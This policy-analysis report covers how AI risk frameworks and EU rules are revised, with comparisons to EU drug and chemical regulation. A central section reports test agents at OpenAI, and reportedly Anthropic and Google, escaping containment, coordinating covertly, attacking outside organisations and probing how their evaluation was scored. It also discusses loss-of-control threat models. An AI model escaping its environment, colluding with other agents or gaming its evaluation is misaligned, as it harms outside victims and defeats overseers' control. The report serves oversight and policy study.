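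Companies are quickest at correcting text. After Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, readers pointed out that the threshold for AI "doubling the rate of progress" could refer either to AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity. Anthropic specified 37 days later that it meant capabilities. No procedure for changing the EU's compute threshold or NIST's profiles has been nearly as fast.

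Not all developers revise their frameworks often. Anthropic has averaged about four months between versions and Google DeepMind almost eight. OpenAI took 16 months to replace its first framework, and by early December 2026 it had kept the second for almost 20 months. Both periods are longer than China's government took to revise its national framework.

Companies have little speed advantage when adding a new category. Google DeepMind took 21 months to add harmful manipulation, about as long as the 20 months NIST took to publish its Generative AI Profile after ChatGPT's release. The EU's ban on tools for intimate images came 16 months after the Commission's consultation ended. These starting points differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little support to the claim that companies are always faster.

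Companies are better at identifying new risks when these are technical dangers that appear first in their own models. OpenAI named sandbagging and the undermining of safeguards in April 2025, while NIST's profile still had no entry for loss of control. A developer can see such behaviour in its test results months before outsiders can study it. With social harms, journalists, doctors and users may see the evidence first, and the company may have little reason to search for it.

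### Loosening a threshold as a model approaches it

A capability threshold is useful only if it can force a developer to do something it would otherwise avoid. Critics object that the developer can avoid this obligation by changing the threshold shortly before a model reaches it, so a threshold could look strict for years without ever delaying a product.

Developers have sometimes revised a rule when a model was close to triggering it. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before using it for a new model. Two weeks after reporting that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had reached its lower threshold for automated research, it replaced its promise to pause. OpenAI abandoned its medium-risk limit two months before describing, in June 2025, how it was preparing for models with high biological capability. These dates don't prove that the companies acted to protect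 their releases, because developers also learn most about a threshold when a model gets close to it, and a company acting in good faith would often revise it then too.

One defence of revising thresholds is that better measurement makes old ones obsolete, and a company shouldn't have to keep a number its own scientists know is meaningless. Anthropic's first policy based a safety margin on a sixfold increase in scale, but the company later admitted it could not confidently predict what such an increase would do. OpenAI stopped repeating its capability tests on models with safeguards because it considered the method flawed.

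Better measurement should make some thresholds stricter and others looser, and the changes in the table do go both ways. Of the 11 changes, four are stricter, three are looser, three redefine a category or threshold, and one has effects in both directions. But better measurement is most convincing as a justification when a company publishes the new evidence. It does little to explain Anthropic's exclusion of insiders, which changed which attackers a model had to be protected from, not how the company measured the model's ability.

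Developers also argue that early rules can be disproportionate. They wrote those rules for models that did not yet exist, and a safeguard that seemed reasonable in 2023 may block useful work without reducing much danger. Anthropic concluded from its first year under such rules that it needed more flexibility, and Google DeepMind tries to keep its measures proportionate to the expected harm. The argument is persuasive if the company can show what burden the old rule would have imposed and why a lighter safeguard is enough. Without that explanation, a company could call almost any burdensome rule disproportionate.

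The hardest defence to assess is that competitors lack safeguards. If another company has already released an equally dangerous model with weak protections, a careful developer may reduce the total risk very little by holding back its own. OpenAI may relax its safeguards in this situation, but only if it rigorously confirms the facts, judges that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully, announces the change and remains more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind also considers the protections on similar public models when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. It may judge its own security adequate if it matches that of models with similar capabilities or risks.

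OpenAI's condition requires a developer that lowers its safeguards to keep them stronger than its competitor's. Suppose one developer's safeguards score 10 for strength and a rival's score 5. Under OpenAI's condition, the first developer could go down to 6 but not to 5. If it only had to match the rival, it could go down to 5, and if a third company then released a similar model with safeguards at 3, both could go down to 3. OpenAI's condition slows this decline but does not stop it, because the developer could still move from 6 to 4 after the third company's release. Preventing the decline then depends on whether OpenAI honestly applies its separate test that total risk must not meaningfully increase.

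The Astra case is partial evidence against the objection. OpenAI left the critical cyber threshold unchanged, acknowledged that the model had crossed it and delayed parts of the work. But within 25 days of first suspecting that Astra might be critical, OpenAI decided for itself that the new safeguards were good enough for release. A company may therefore keep a threshold and still control how much that threshold constrains it.

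Developers could answer most of these doubts by reporting results under both the old and new thresholds for the first model released after a change. Anyone could then see whether the revision had affected the decision. This would take little extra work, since the company would usually have run the old tests already, and the company could still correct a bad rule.

### How categories spread between companies

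Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta later joined. The Forum publishes technical reports on assessing and managing the risks of advanced models, but it cannot require members to add a risk category. Its members have agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities.

The Forum has some influence on the frameworks. OpenAI lists it among the sources of feedback it uses to decide which risks to track, and Google DeepMind refers readers to the Forum's reports. Shared reports can help companies define thresholds in similar terms or use comparable tests. Examples of a member adopting a category because of the Forum are much harder to find.

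Companies credit one another more directly. OpenAI acknowledged that its five criteria drew on Meta's framework and that its reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's. In its legal framework, OpenAI traced its approach partly to METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies. A new idea can therefore spread because a competitor publishes it, and a Forum report may mainly help other companies adopt it consistently.

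OpenAI and Google, both founding members of the Forum, revised their treatment of harmful manipulation in opposite directions within five months in 2025. OpenAI returned to the subject only in the framework it wrote for its legal duties, so the EU code's compulsory list seems to have done more to align the two companies' approaches than voluntary cooperation had.

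## The July 2026 agent break-in as a test of the procedures

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators and regulators were gathering facts about the break-in within weeks. But as of early December, no government or developer appears to have changed a risk category or threshold because of it.

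### What happened, and which parts the lists covered

METR published an independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. In July, Stan had reported that the agents were trying to cheat on their own evaluation. METR reported more specifically that their main aim seemed to be to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation, not to steal the answers.

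Other developers had similar failures. A Claude model that Anthropic was testing reached the internet and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). On 18 September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

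Existing risk lists already included the main dangers in the break-in. Cyber offence and loss of control are two of the four compulsory risks in the EU code, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all signed. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked cybersecurity and put the undermining of safeguards in a research category. NIST's Generative AI Profile covered help with cyberattacks but had no entry for loss of control.

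The lists covered two features of the incident poorly, one of which was coordination among agents. Risk categories and capability thresholds mostly concern what one model can do or help a person do. None of the main frameworks has a separate category for harm that many agents cause together, and coordination is at most one factor to consider under a broader risk.

The chance of an escape depends heavily on the number of agents. Suppose that each agent had a 0.5% chance of finding a way out of the test environment. A test of a single agent would almost always end without an escape. If 700 agents tried independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.995^700, or about 97%. If the agents share what they learn, the others can then use the same way out.

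The agents also did their damage during a test, while developers' thresholds mainly determine which safeguards a model needs before release. Google DeepMind had extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments in September 2025. This was an improvement, but a company may not consider an evaluation a deployment.

### From the first reports to the Commission's inquiries

News of the break-in came out in the week beginning Monday 20 July. The table counts from that Monday, so its figures may be up to six days too high.

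| Date in 2026 | Days elapsed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August | 13 | The Commission gains enforcement powers over general-purpose models |
| 26 August | 37 | METR publishes its investigation, and OpenAI its official report |
| 29 August | 40 | The Commission confirms its first information requests to AI providers |
| 21 September | 63 | The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI publishes a brief |
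| 9 October | 81 | The EU scientific panel holds a special meeting |
| 14 October | 86 | Euronews reports requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents |
| 23 November | 126 | The EU scientific panel discusses the scope of its work on loss of control |
| 4 December | 137 | Bloomberg reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations |

The Commission's new powers happened to take effect soon after the break-in, on 2 August, a date legislators had set two years earlier. Until then, the Commission had depended on companies' cooperation. Anthropic, for example, agreed only in June to share its Mythos model with the EU, after months of requests, The Next Web reported. The Commission can now fine a company just for refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation, according to a lawyer quoted by The Next Web.

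OpenAI and Anthropic had already told EU officials about their incidents, JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) reported in August. The Commission sent its first formal requests to a much broader group of more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, according to a Reuters interview in Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026). It asked how providers protect their models, whether they allow independent testing and how they monitor models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the security questions covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

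The European Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents themselves. The AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarizing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Stanciuc dates the requests to October, though the exact day isn't public. The Commission asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, safety and security. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

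The inquiry was still at this stage in early December. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to open that month or in January, but the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents on safety incidents from both companies on 14 October, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites.

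### Two expert panels

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI announced its first thematic brief on 21 September in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). The panel's 40 experts define loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Researchers had long warned that this could happen if an agent had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it to, and all three conditions were present in July.

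The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offered two explanations for the break-in. The simpler is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity, in which case the existing risk categories are probably adequate and companies need to secure their test environments. The more worrying is that the way developers now train agents can give them their own goals, and that such agents may deliberately disobey safety instructions and hide what they do. Securing test environments would then address only part of the problem, and developers would need thresholds for how a model tends to behave as well as for what it can do.

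The panel also found that the governance problem is moving from AI models to AI agents. This is difficult for the EU because its stricter class, compute threshold and code all apply to models. But the panel's brief is non-prescriptive, so no authority has to respond to it.

The EU's scientific panel met 18 days after the brief came out, in a special meeting called by the European Commission to discuss loss-of-control incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the experts told Virkkunen that leading developers were investing in ever more powerful models while their cybersecurity and safety practices were inadequate. They also warned that many incidents may go unreported, and that more capable models tend to depart further from their designers' intentions.

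The AI Office used the panel's questions in its requests to the two companies, so the meeting had a practical result without a qualified alert. On 23 November, however, the panel's members were still deciding what their work on loss of control should cover. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the UN panel and is a member of the EU's, so agreement between the two panels is weaker evidence than if they shared no members.

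### Facts gathered, but no list revised

None of the main frameworks appears to have added or changed a risk category or threshold in response to the break-in.

| Framework | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Same four compulsory risks as in July 2025 |
| EU compute threshold | Still 10^25 FLOP |
| NIST's Generative AI Profile | Not revised since July 2024 |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Version of April 2025, with a promise to "evolve" it |
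| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Version of April 2026 |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Version of 8 July 2026, from before the news of the break-in |

OpenAI came closest to a formal revision by promising to change its framework, partly in response to the break-in. The company may also have changed unpublished test procedures, and the Commission's questions should reveal any such changes.

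About three months after the break-in, NIST and two other US agencies, both focused on security, published voluntary practices for handling agent incidents. The practices match the July incident so closely that the summer's events probably influenced them, but the practices did not change NIST's list of risks.

The lack of revisions isn't necessarily a failure. The EU code already includes loss of control and cyber offence, so neither needed to be added. Waiting for METR's findings before changing a definition was also sensible, because the first news reports described the agents' goals less precisely. Meanwhile, signatories could start testing groups of agents under the loss-of-control category without any change to the code's text.

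That defence weakens with time. By the end of September, METR had described how the agents worked together, and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had pointed to the shift from models to agents. The AI Office could then have started a limited update of the code, for example to require tests of many agents at once. If it had begun on 9 October and taken the same 283 days as the original drafting, the new text would have been ready in mid-July 2027, almost exactly a year after the break-in. The Office had not announced an update by early December, so the actual date would be later.

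Revising the code also wouldn't settle the question of timing, because an extra risk category would do little about a model that the AI Act doesn't cover.

### Whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing

The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A provider is a company that places a model on the market, meaning it makes the model available in the EU for the first time. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) argues that these definitions create a gap, because the duties to evaluate a model, secure it and report incidents seem to apply only to models on the market.

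The European Commission disagrees. It told Soares that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. The July escape is a practical argument for this reading, because a developer that assessed loss of control only on the day of release would have missed the period when the agents escaped. The reading also fits the purpose of the rules, since a company can't do much about the risks of a finished model if it ignored them during training.

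An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a narrower version, which Bot Mutiny quotes: "We won't enforce in the testing phase." The official added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. That incident affected customers in the EU. Euronews reported that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

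The two positions differ on when the AI Office could act. Suppose a developer runs a thousand agents behind weak security for six months, and one of them breaks into a European hospital. If the duties apply throughout the model's life, the AI Office could step in during those six months. On the official's version, it would have to wait until the break-in. It could then fine the developer, but the risk assessment would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

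Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, rejects both positions. He told Euronews that the Act clearly doesn't apply to development and testing, and that its drafters never foresaw agents escaping from a test. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service because the agent got out. His argument about the wording is strong, because placing something on the market normally means deciding to offer it to customers, and OpenAI made no such decision about these agents.

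Another lawyer, Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is less certain. He told Soares that experts have not agreed on how the AI Office can use its powers while a developer is still testing a model. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment when a product reaches the market. He also mentions the Product Liability Directive, an EU law that lets manufacturers argue in their defence that they never meant a product to leave their control. With AI, he says, that raises the question of whether a company's good intentions are enough, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent the escape.

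*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the EU AI Act may cover models that a company never releases. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report its incident under the Act, but that providers may not have to report future ones.

The case could depend on whether each model was already on the EU market, because the exemption covers only models that are not. Stan named Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, as one of two models involved, while Euronews described the incidents as happening before the models were on the EU market. If Sol was already on sale in the EU when the agents escaped, OpenAI could hardly rely on the exemption for that model. It would be much harder for the Commission to apply the rules to an experimental model.

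A formal investigation would force the Commission to choose a position and defend it, and the EU's courts could then settle the matter. The Commission could also explain how it interprets the definition in non-binding guidelines within a few months. Parliament and the Council could remove the doubt by amending the definition, which would take almost eight months from proposal to signature at the pace of the 2026 Omnibus.

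Some US states have tried to avoid the problem. Huxiu reports that Illinois's AI safety law explicitly covers development as well as deployment. California counts the computation used in further training towards its threshold. But the main disclosure duties in these laws still depend on deployment, and the states regulate training only indirectly, through assessments of internal use and yearly outside audits.

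### Whether the existing rules are enough

Virkkunen told Reuters on 9 October, the day of the special meeting, that the EU's rules can deal with rogue AI systems. She dismissed complaints from technology companies that the Act was already out of date. She argued that legislators had prepared for new developments by requiring risk assessments, outside experts and continued monitoring, instead of trying to predict each danger. A Commission spokesperson had said in September that the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards.

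Virkkunen is largely right about the risk categories. The code already covered both main dangers, and the AI Office could question companies about the escapes without waiting for a new law. Writing another rule might also have distracted a small office from using the ones it had.

The critics mostly fault the Commission's enforcement. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted and that the Commission's working methods were too slow for AI, according to Uuk's summary of Politico's reporting. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's negotiators on the Act, believes the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. The civil-society groups that wrote to EU leaders in November wanted the Commission to follow its information requests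 with evaluations and, if necessary, to fine companies and remove models from the market.

Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin points out that a provider could get around the Commission's power to withdraw a model by saying that it has shut the model down and is using another. He wants regulators to check whether OpenAI and Anthropic are keeping the promises they made when they signed the code, and perhaps to restrict a model's access to the internet until its developer has fixed the problem. These measures would suit the July incident much better than a market ban, because the agents did not need to be on the market to cause harm.

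The critics' best evidence comes from an earlier incident. In May 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software for the Ruby programming language. According to Soares, the Commission has admitted that OpenAI did not submit a report the Act required. Huxiu adds that OpenAI's staff had noticed unusual communication between agents during tests in May but let training continue. A report that month might have warned the AI Office about two months before the attack on Hugging Face, though the Office could not yet have fined OpenAI or compelled it to answer questions.

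The AI Office's staffing limits what it can do with the answers it receives. According to Agence Europe, 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety. The Commission sent its August requests to more than 30 providers, so the office has little more than one safety specialist per reply. These specialists must also evaluate models, support the scientific panel and prepare any formal investigation. Checking OpenAI's account of what its 1,200 agents did in the test that went wrong could occupy several people for weeks.

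More staff could shorten the gap between a company's first disclosure and detailed questions about it. In this case the gap was about 12 weeks, even though the break-in was widely known and both companies had disclosed it themselves. But recruiting staff would take time, and having more of them would not settle the legal dispute.

### What one incident can and cannot show

The July break-in was serious and well documented, yet the risk list had not been revised 137 days later, so such incidents do not automatically lead to a revision. The case also shows that the Act is unclear about testing, since the Commission and experienced lawyers read the same definitions differently.

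The July 2026 break-in is very weak evidence of how often the procedures notice a new danger. The public knows about it because OpenAI disclosed it, and disclosed incidents can't show how many others went undisclosed. Adding the May incident helps only slightly. OpenAI told the AI Office about one of the two escapes and did not report the other. That is a reporting rate of 50%, but with only two cases, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 99%.

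The July break-in was also an easy case because it was sudden, had an identifiable victim outside the company, and matched risks already on the lists. Gradual harm from AI companions has none of these features. The fact-finding in 2026 was therefore probably about as fast as can be expected, and officials may take longer than 40 days to respond to a less visible danger.

The incident also cannot show whether the lists themselves are reliable. If experts conclude that OpenAI mainly failed at basic security, leaving the categories alone will have been correct, and a new category for groups of agents might have been a false alarm. But if agents at several companies keep cooperating to get around their controls, not adding one will look like a missed risk.

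The replies from OpenAI and Anthropic could provide some of the missing evidence, because the Commission asked them to report every breach of containment, not just the well-known ones. A complete count would show how many breaches the companies had not disclosed. The Commission could publish the totals without describing how any agent escaped, but it has not said whether it will.

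## What similar procedures have achieved in other fields

Drug and chemical regulators have used procedures like those for AI risks for decades, so they have a much longer track record. The EU's experts can now assess a new drug within three months of opening a formal inquiry. But the EU brought one stimulant under EU-wide control only in 2026, 12 years after first recording it.

### From a police seizure to an EU-wide ban

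The closest parallel to the AI Act's procedures is the EU's system for new psychoactive substances, which are drugs that the UN drug conventions don't cover but that may be as harmful as those they do. The system combines early warning, expert assessment and delegated acts. National authorities report new substances to the European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA), which shares the information with other countries. The system has recorded more than 1,000 of these substances since 1997, according to EUDA's *EU takes action to control three harmful new drugs* (2026).

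The Council of the EU's text of the agency's founding regulation lets the agency, the Commission or a majority of member states start a formal inquiry into a substance. The agency gathers information from national authorities, Europol and the EU's medicines regulator, and writes an initial report. The Commission can then ask the agency's Scientific Committee to assess the risks. If the risks are severe, the Commission adopts a delegated act that adds the substance to the EU's legal definition of a drug. Every member state except Denmark must then make trafficking in it a crime.

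Three related stimulants, 2-MMC, NEP and 4-BMC, went through this procedure in 2025 and 2026. The table shows the timing for 2-MMC, using dates from EUDA (2025), the Council of the EU and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2025/2062* (2025).

| Step | Time limit | Time for 2-MMC |
|---|---|---|
| Initial report | Five weeks, or six for a group of similar substances | 35 days |
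| Commission requests a risk assessment | Two weeks | 11 days |
| Scientific Committee's assessment | Six weeks, unless the Commission extends it | 42 days |
| Commission adopts the delegated act | "Without undue delay" | 140 days |
| Objection period, publication and entry into force | Two months to object, extendable by two | 90 days |
| Countries change their laws | Six months | 181 days |

The steps with time limits set in weeks took 88 days in total, and the agency and the Commission met every deadline. The Commission then took 140 days to complete the one step without a fixed limit. The procedure lasted 499 days, about 16 months, from the first request for information to the deadline for national laws.

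The compute threshold has the same weak point, since most of its delay has come from the Commission's own preparation. Unlike the AI Act, the drug rules in the Council of the EU's *Council Framework Decision 2004/757/JHA* (2004) require the Commission to explain itself to Parliament and the Council if it decides, within six weeks of receiving an assessment, that no delegated act is necessary. This makes an open refusal harder, but it doesn't stop the Commission from taking longer.

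### What the 2018 reform changed

The drug procedure took its present form on 23 November 2018, when a reform began to apply (EMCDDA, *New legislation, bringing faster response to new drugs, applies from today*, 2018). Before the reform, the Council decided whether to control each substance. Now the Commission decides, and Parliament and the Council can object. The reform also set the six-week limit for risk assessments and gave countries six months to change their laws instead of 12, according to EUDA, as the EMCDDA is now called.

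These changes shortened the formal procedure, but their effect on the total delay is less clear. Under the old rules, the stimulant mephedrone took 33 months from its first notification in March 2008 to the Council's decision in December 2010. Under the new rules, the opioid isotonitazene took about a year and a half from its appearance in Europe in 2019 to a delegated act. 2-MMC took more than 11 years from its notification in May 2014 to a delegated act.

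The procedure does not account for all of that time, because 2-MMC almost disappeared from the European market between 2018 and 2021 before returning in 2022. EUDA began monitoring it intensively in July 2024 and opened the formal inquiry in February 2025. The revision took about four years from the drug's return, and more than half of that time had passed before the inquiry began. By the time the Commission acted, 21 of the 27 member states already controlled 2-MMC, so the delegated act mainly closed gaps between national controls.

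Cychlorphine, a synthetic opioid, shows how much harm can occur before a formal inquiry starts. Swedish police seized less than a gram of it in August 2024. The European Union Drugs Agency notified the other countries in February 2025 and placed the drug under intensive monitoring 18 days later (EUDA, 2026). That was quick given the thin evidence, as countries had reported only 18 seizures for all of 2024. But the agency did not decide to open a formal inquiry until 13 April 2026. By the end of March, four countries had reported 31 deaths of people who had taken cychlorphine, 30 of them since August 2025. Investigators found that the drug had caused or contributed to at least 17 of the deaths.

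In Latvia, the share of tested used syringes containing cychlorphine rose from 6% in late 2024 to 56% a year later. The warning system was therefore working, and the delay came from deciding when a warning was serious enough to act on. EUDA has five criteria for that decision, including health problems, drug seizures and similarity to better-known drugs, but no deadline for applying them. The scientific panel similarly has no deadline for deciding whether to send a qualified alert, and the AI Office's two-week limit starts only after the panel has decided to send one.

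The UK can act faster in such cases by issuing a temporary order that controls a drug for up to a year while experts gather evidence. It did this in 2026 for seven opioids in the same family as cychlorphine. AI regulators could similarly add a risk category for a year and drop it unless the evidence improved.

### More than 1,000 substances and 32 additions

EUDA was monitoring 1,050 new substances at the end of 2025, according to its *European Drug Report 2026* (2026). The EU's own list of controlled drugs contained 27 substances by June 2021. The EU added two more in 2022 and the three stimulants in January 2026, bringing the total to 32, or about 3% of the number monitored. Only eight of the 32 were new additions under the reformed procedure.

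The low share is not in itself a failure, because the EU's definition of a drug automatically includes everything that the UN conventions control, and many countries have wider bans of their own. Most new substances also disappear without any EU action. Countries found only about 400 of them in seizures in 2024. Banning all 1,050 individually would have taken a great deal of work, much of it on drugs that hardly anyone was selling.

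This division between a long watch list and a short control list would suit AI. A country can report a new drug after a single seizure because the report doesn't ban anything. By contrast, there is no public record of which risks officials are watching beyond the four that the EU code of practice makes compulsory, or of what evidence would lead them to add a fifth.

### Whether sellers moved to uncontrolled drugs

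The strongest evidence that sellers switch drugs after a ban also comes from 2-MMC. The Netherlands banned a nearly identical drug, 3-MMC, in October 2021. Police and customs across Europe recorded nine cases of 2-MMC powder, weighing 39 grams in total, between 2018 and 2021, and 1,902 cases, weighing 45.7 tonnes, between 2022 and 2024. Drug-checking services, which test samples that users bring in, found that sellers had passed off about 79% of the 2-MMC samples as another drug, mostly 3-MMC.

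The ban was probably not the only cause. European suppliers had begun importing related stimulants from India in bulk in 2019, so the supply might have grown anyway. But the timing and the false labels together are good evidence that 2-MMC took over much of the market for 3-MMC. EUDA's *Precursor assessment report of 2-bromo-4′-methylpropiophenone* (2026) notes that several closely related drugs also appeared after the EU and the UN controlled mephedrone.

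The pattern is less clear for opioids. Since 2019, nitazenes have largely replaced fentanyl derivatives among Europe's new opioids, and more recently another family, the orphines, has begun to replace nitazenes. EUDA suggests that China's ban on all nitazenes in July 2025 may have contributed to the shift to orphines. But cychlorphine, an orphine, may have been in Europe by June 2024, so the ban could help explain why it spread but not why it first appeared.

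Banning a whole chemical family makes it harder for producers to evade the ban by changing one part of a molecule. After China did this for synthetic cannabinoids in 2021, supplies to Europe fell sharply, although some production then seems to have moved there. EUDA credits such controls with reducing the number of new drugs each year, which was 66 in 2016 and 50 in 2025. But the market did not shrink, and countries seized or imported a record 55 tonnes of these drugs in 2024.

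The EU also tries to control the chemicals producers need to make the drugs. EUDA (2026) reported new rules for nine of these precursors, eight of them used for synthetic stimulants, and the rules applied from 18 September 2026. Producers have responded to earlier controls of this kind by creating chemicals, called "designer precursors", specifically to get around them.

Both approaches have counterparts in AI. A category such as loss of control resembles a ban on a whole family, because it covers any model that causes the harm, however its developer built it. A compute threshold resembles precursor control, because it restricts an input and becomes less effective when developers can get the same result another way, such as through distillation. Deliberate avoidance should be a smaller problem in AI, since the leading developers are few, well known and mostly trying to sell lawful products.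 But a developer can also end up below a compute threshold unintentionally, by training more efficiently.

### The EU's candidate list of hazardous chemicals

Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, the European Chemicals Agency keeps a candidate list of "substances of very high concern", including chemicals that cause cancer, damage fertility or build up in the environment. The agency published the first list in October 2008 with 15 entries. It usually adds to the list twice a year, and by the end of 2025 the list had about 250 entries.

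A member state, or the agency at the Commission's request, proposes a substance and supplies the scientific case. Other countries have 60 days to comment. If anyone comments, the agency has 15 days to pass the file to a committee of member states, which has 30 days to agree unanimously. The deadlines add up to three and a half months. If the committee can't agree, the Commission takes over and the decision can take much longer. The work before a proposal can also take much longer, particularly when companies must first carry out missing safety tests.

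One reason the list grows steadily is that an entry has modest but immediate effects. A supplier whose product contains more than 0.1% of a listed substance by weight must tell its business customers and any consumers who ask. A ban or a requirement for special permission needs a separate decision. The EU code could use the same two stages. It could immediately require companies to report on a newly listed AI risk, and only after further review require them to reduce it.

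Like the drug system, the candidate list long dealt mainly with one substance at a time, and companies replaced listed chemicals with similar ones. When the EU restricted the use of bisphenol A in till receipts from January 2020, many paper makers switched to bisphenol S. The agency had listed bisphenol A in January 2017 but did not list bisphenol S until January 2023.

The agency now examines many chemicals in groups. In 2022, it and national authorities published an assessment of 148 bisphenols and recommended restricting more than 30 of them. By assessing the chemicals together, regulators could identify dangerous substitutes before companies adopted them. The assessment doesn't show how many years grouping saves, and a very large group can be slow to regulate. In January 2023, five countries proposed restricting more than 10,000 long-lasting chemicals known as PFAS, and the agency's committees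 needed more than three years to evaluate the proposal because the chemicals have so many uses.

AI regulators face the same choice when they define a new category. A narrow category, such as emotional dependence on companion chatbots, would be quicker to agree on but would miss the same harm in a tutoring app. A broad one, such as harm to mental health, would cover both kinds of app but give companies much more to dispute.

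### How accurate horizon scans have been

Very few horizon scans have been systematically checked for accuracy. The best-known check comes from conservation. Since 2009 a group led by the Cambridge zoologist William Sutherland has chosen about 15 little-known issues a year that might affect the natural world. It uses a variant of the Delphi method in which members score the issues, discuss the highest-scoring ones, and then score those again.

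In 2019 Sutherland and colleagues looked back at the 15 issues from their first scan.

| What happened within ten years | Issues |
|---|---|
| Widespread effects | 5 |
| Moderate effects | 6 |
| Minor effects | 1 |
| The issue did not emerge | 3 |

Eleven of the 15 issues (73%), including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had at least moderate effects. That is impressive, since the group had chosen the issues partly because few people knew about them. But the sample is so small that a 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 45% to 92%, assuming the issues were typical of the group's choices. Sutherland and colleagues were also judging their own work, and could have been generous about which effects they counted as "moderate".

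The review started from the issues that the group had chosen, so it couldn't show how many important ones the scan had missed. A scan limited to 15 issues a year is bound to miss some. Measuring how many would take an independent list of the issues that became important over the same ten years. If that list had 20 issues and the scan had included eight, it would have missed 60%, even if all the group's choices had proved correct.

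The European Food Safety Authority has a more official process. A network of national experts discusses possible new dangers in food and judges whether each is really emerging, for example because people have begun to eat much more of a known contaminant. The authority publishes the issues the network discusses, and their number shows how active the network is, but the authority doesn't appear to have published a comparable check of how many later proved important.

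For AI scans, these studies are encouraging about false alarms but provide almost no information about missed risks. The International AI Safety Report and the AI Office could record which issues they rejected and why, so that someone could check those decisions later. Ten years is too long to wait for results in AI, but someone could repeat the exercise after two years.

### Why a laboratory test has no equivalent in AI

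Swedish analysts identified cychlorphine in 0.96 grams of powder using two standard laboratory methods. Another well-equipped laboratory would get the same result from the same powder. Some laboratories can't tell 2-MMC from 3-MMC, and EUDA had to leave unclear results out of its figures, but better equipment removes this uncertainty.

The result of a test on an AI model depends much more on the people who run it than the result of a chemical test does. The same model may fail at a cyberattack when testers give it a simple instruction and succeed when they give it better tools, more time or many attempts. If each team of testers had a 60% chance of finding a dangerous ability that a model has, one team would miss it 40% of the time, and three teams working independently would all miss it about 6% of the time. A negative result therefore never shows that the ability is absent, and a regulator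 that waits for the certainty of a chemical test will wait too long.

AI models also change in a way that molecules don't. The 2-MMC that customs officers seized in 2014 was the same substance as the 2-MMC that arrived in 2024, so toxicologists could build on a decade of earlier work. The EU took 499 days to control 2-MMC, and a developer may replace its leading model several times in that period. A procedure that long would be almost useless for dealing with one model. It would be more suitable for a risk category such as cyber offence, which remains a danger whichever model is the latest.

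The drug system also depends on evidence of harm that has already happened. Public authorities collect this evidence themselves from police seizures, poisonings and deaths, whereas developers hold much of the evidence about AI. Counting cases could work for gradual harms, such as those linked to AI companions, if hospitals and coroners recorded them. It would be a very poor way to identify a model that can help someone start an epidemic, because the evidence would come only after people had been harmed.

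However, the EU controlled the drug 4-BMC before any country had reported a death or confirmed poisoning from it. The Commission relied on large recent seizures and on the drug's similarity to stimulants already known to be dangerous. An AI regulator could similarly presume that a new model has the dangerous abilities of existing models with similar general performance, until its developer shows otherwise. The presumption would be weaker than in chemistry, because two models with similar scores can differ greatly in one skill, but it would let the regulator act before anyone had found a perfect test.
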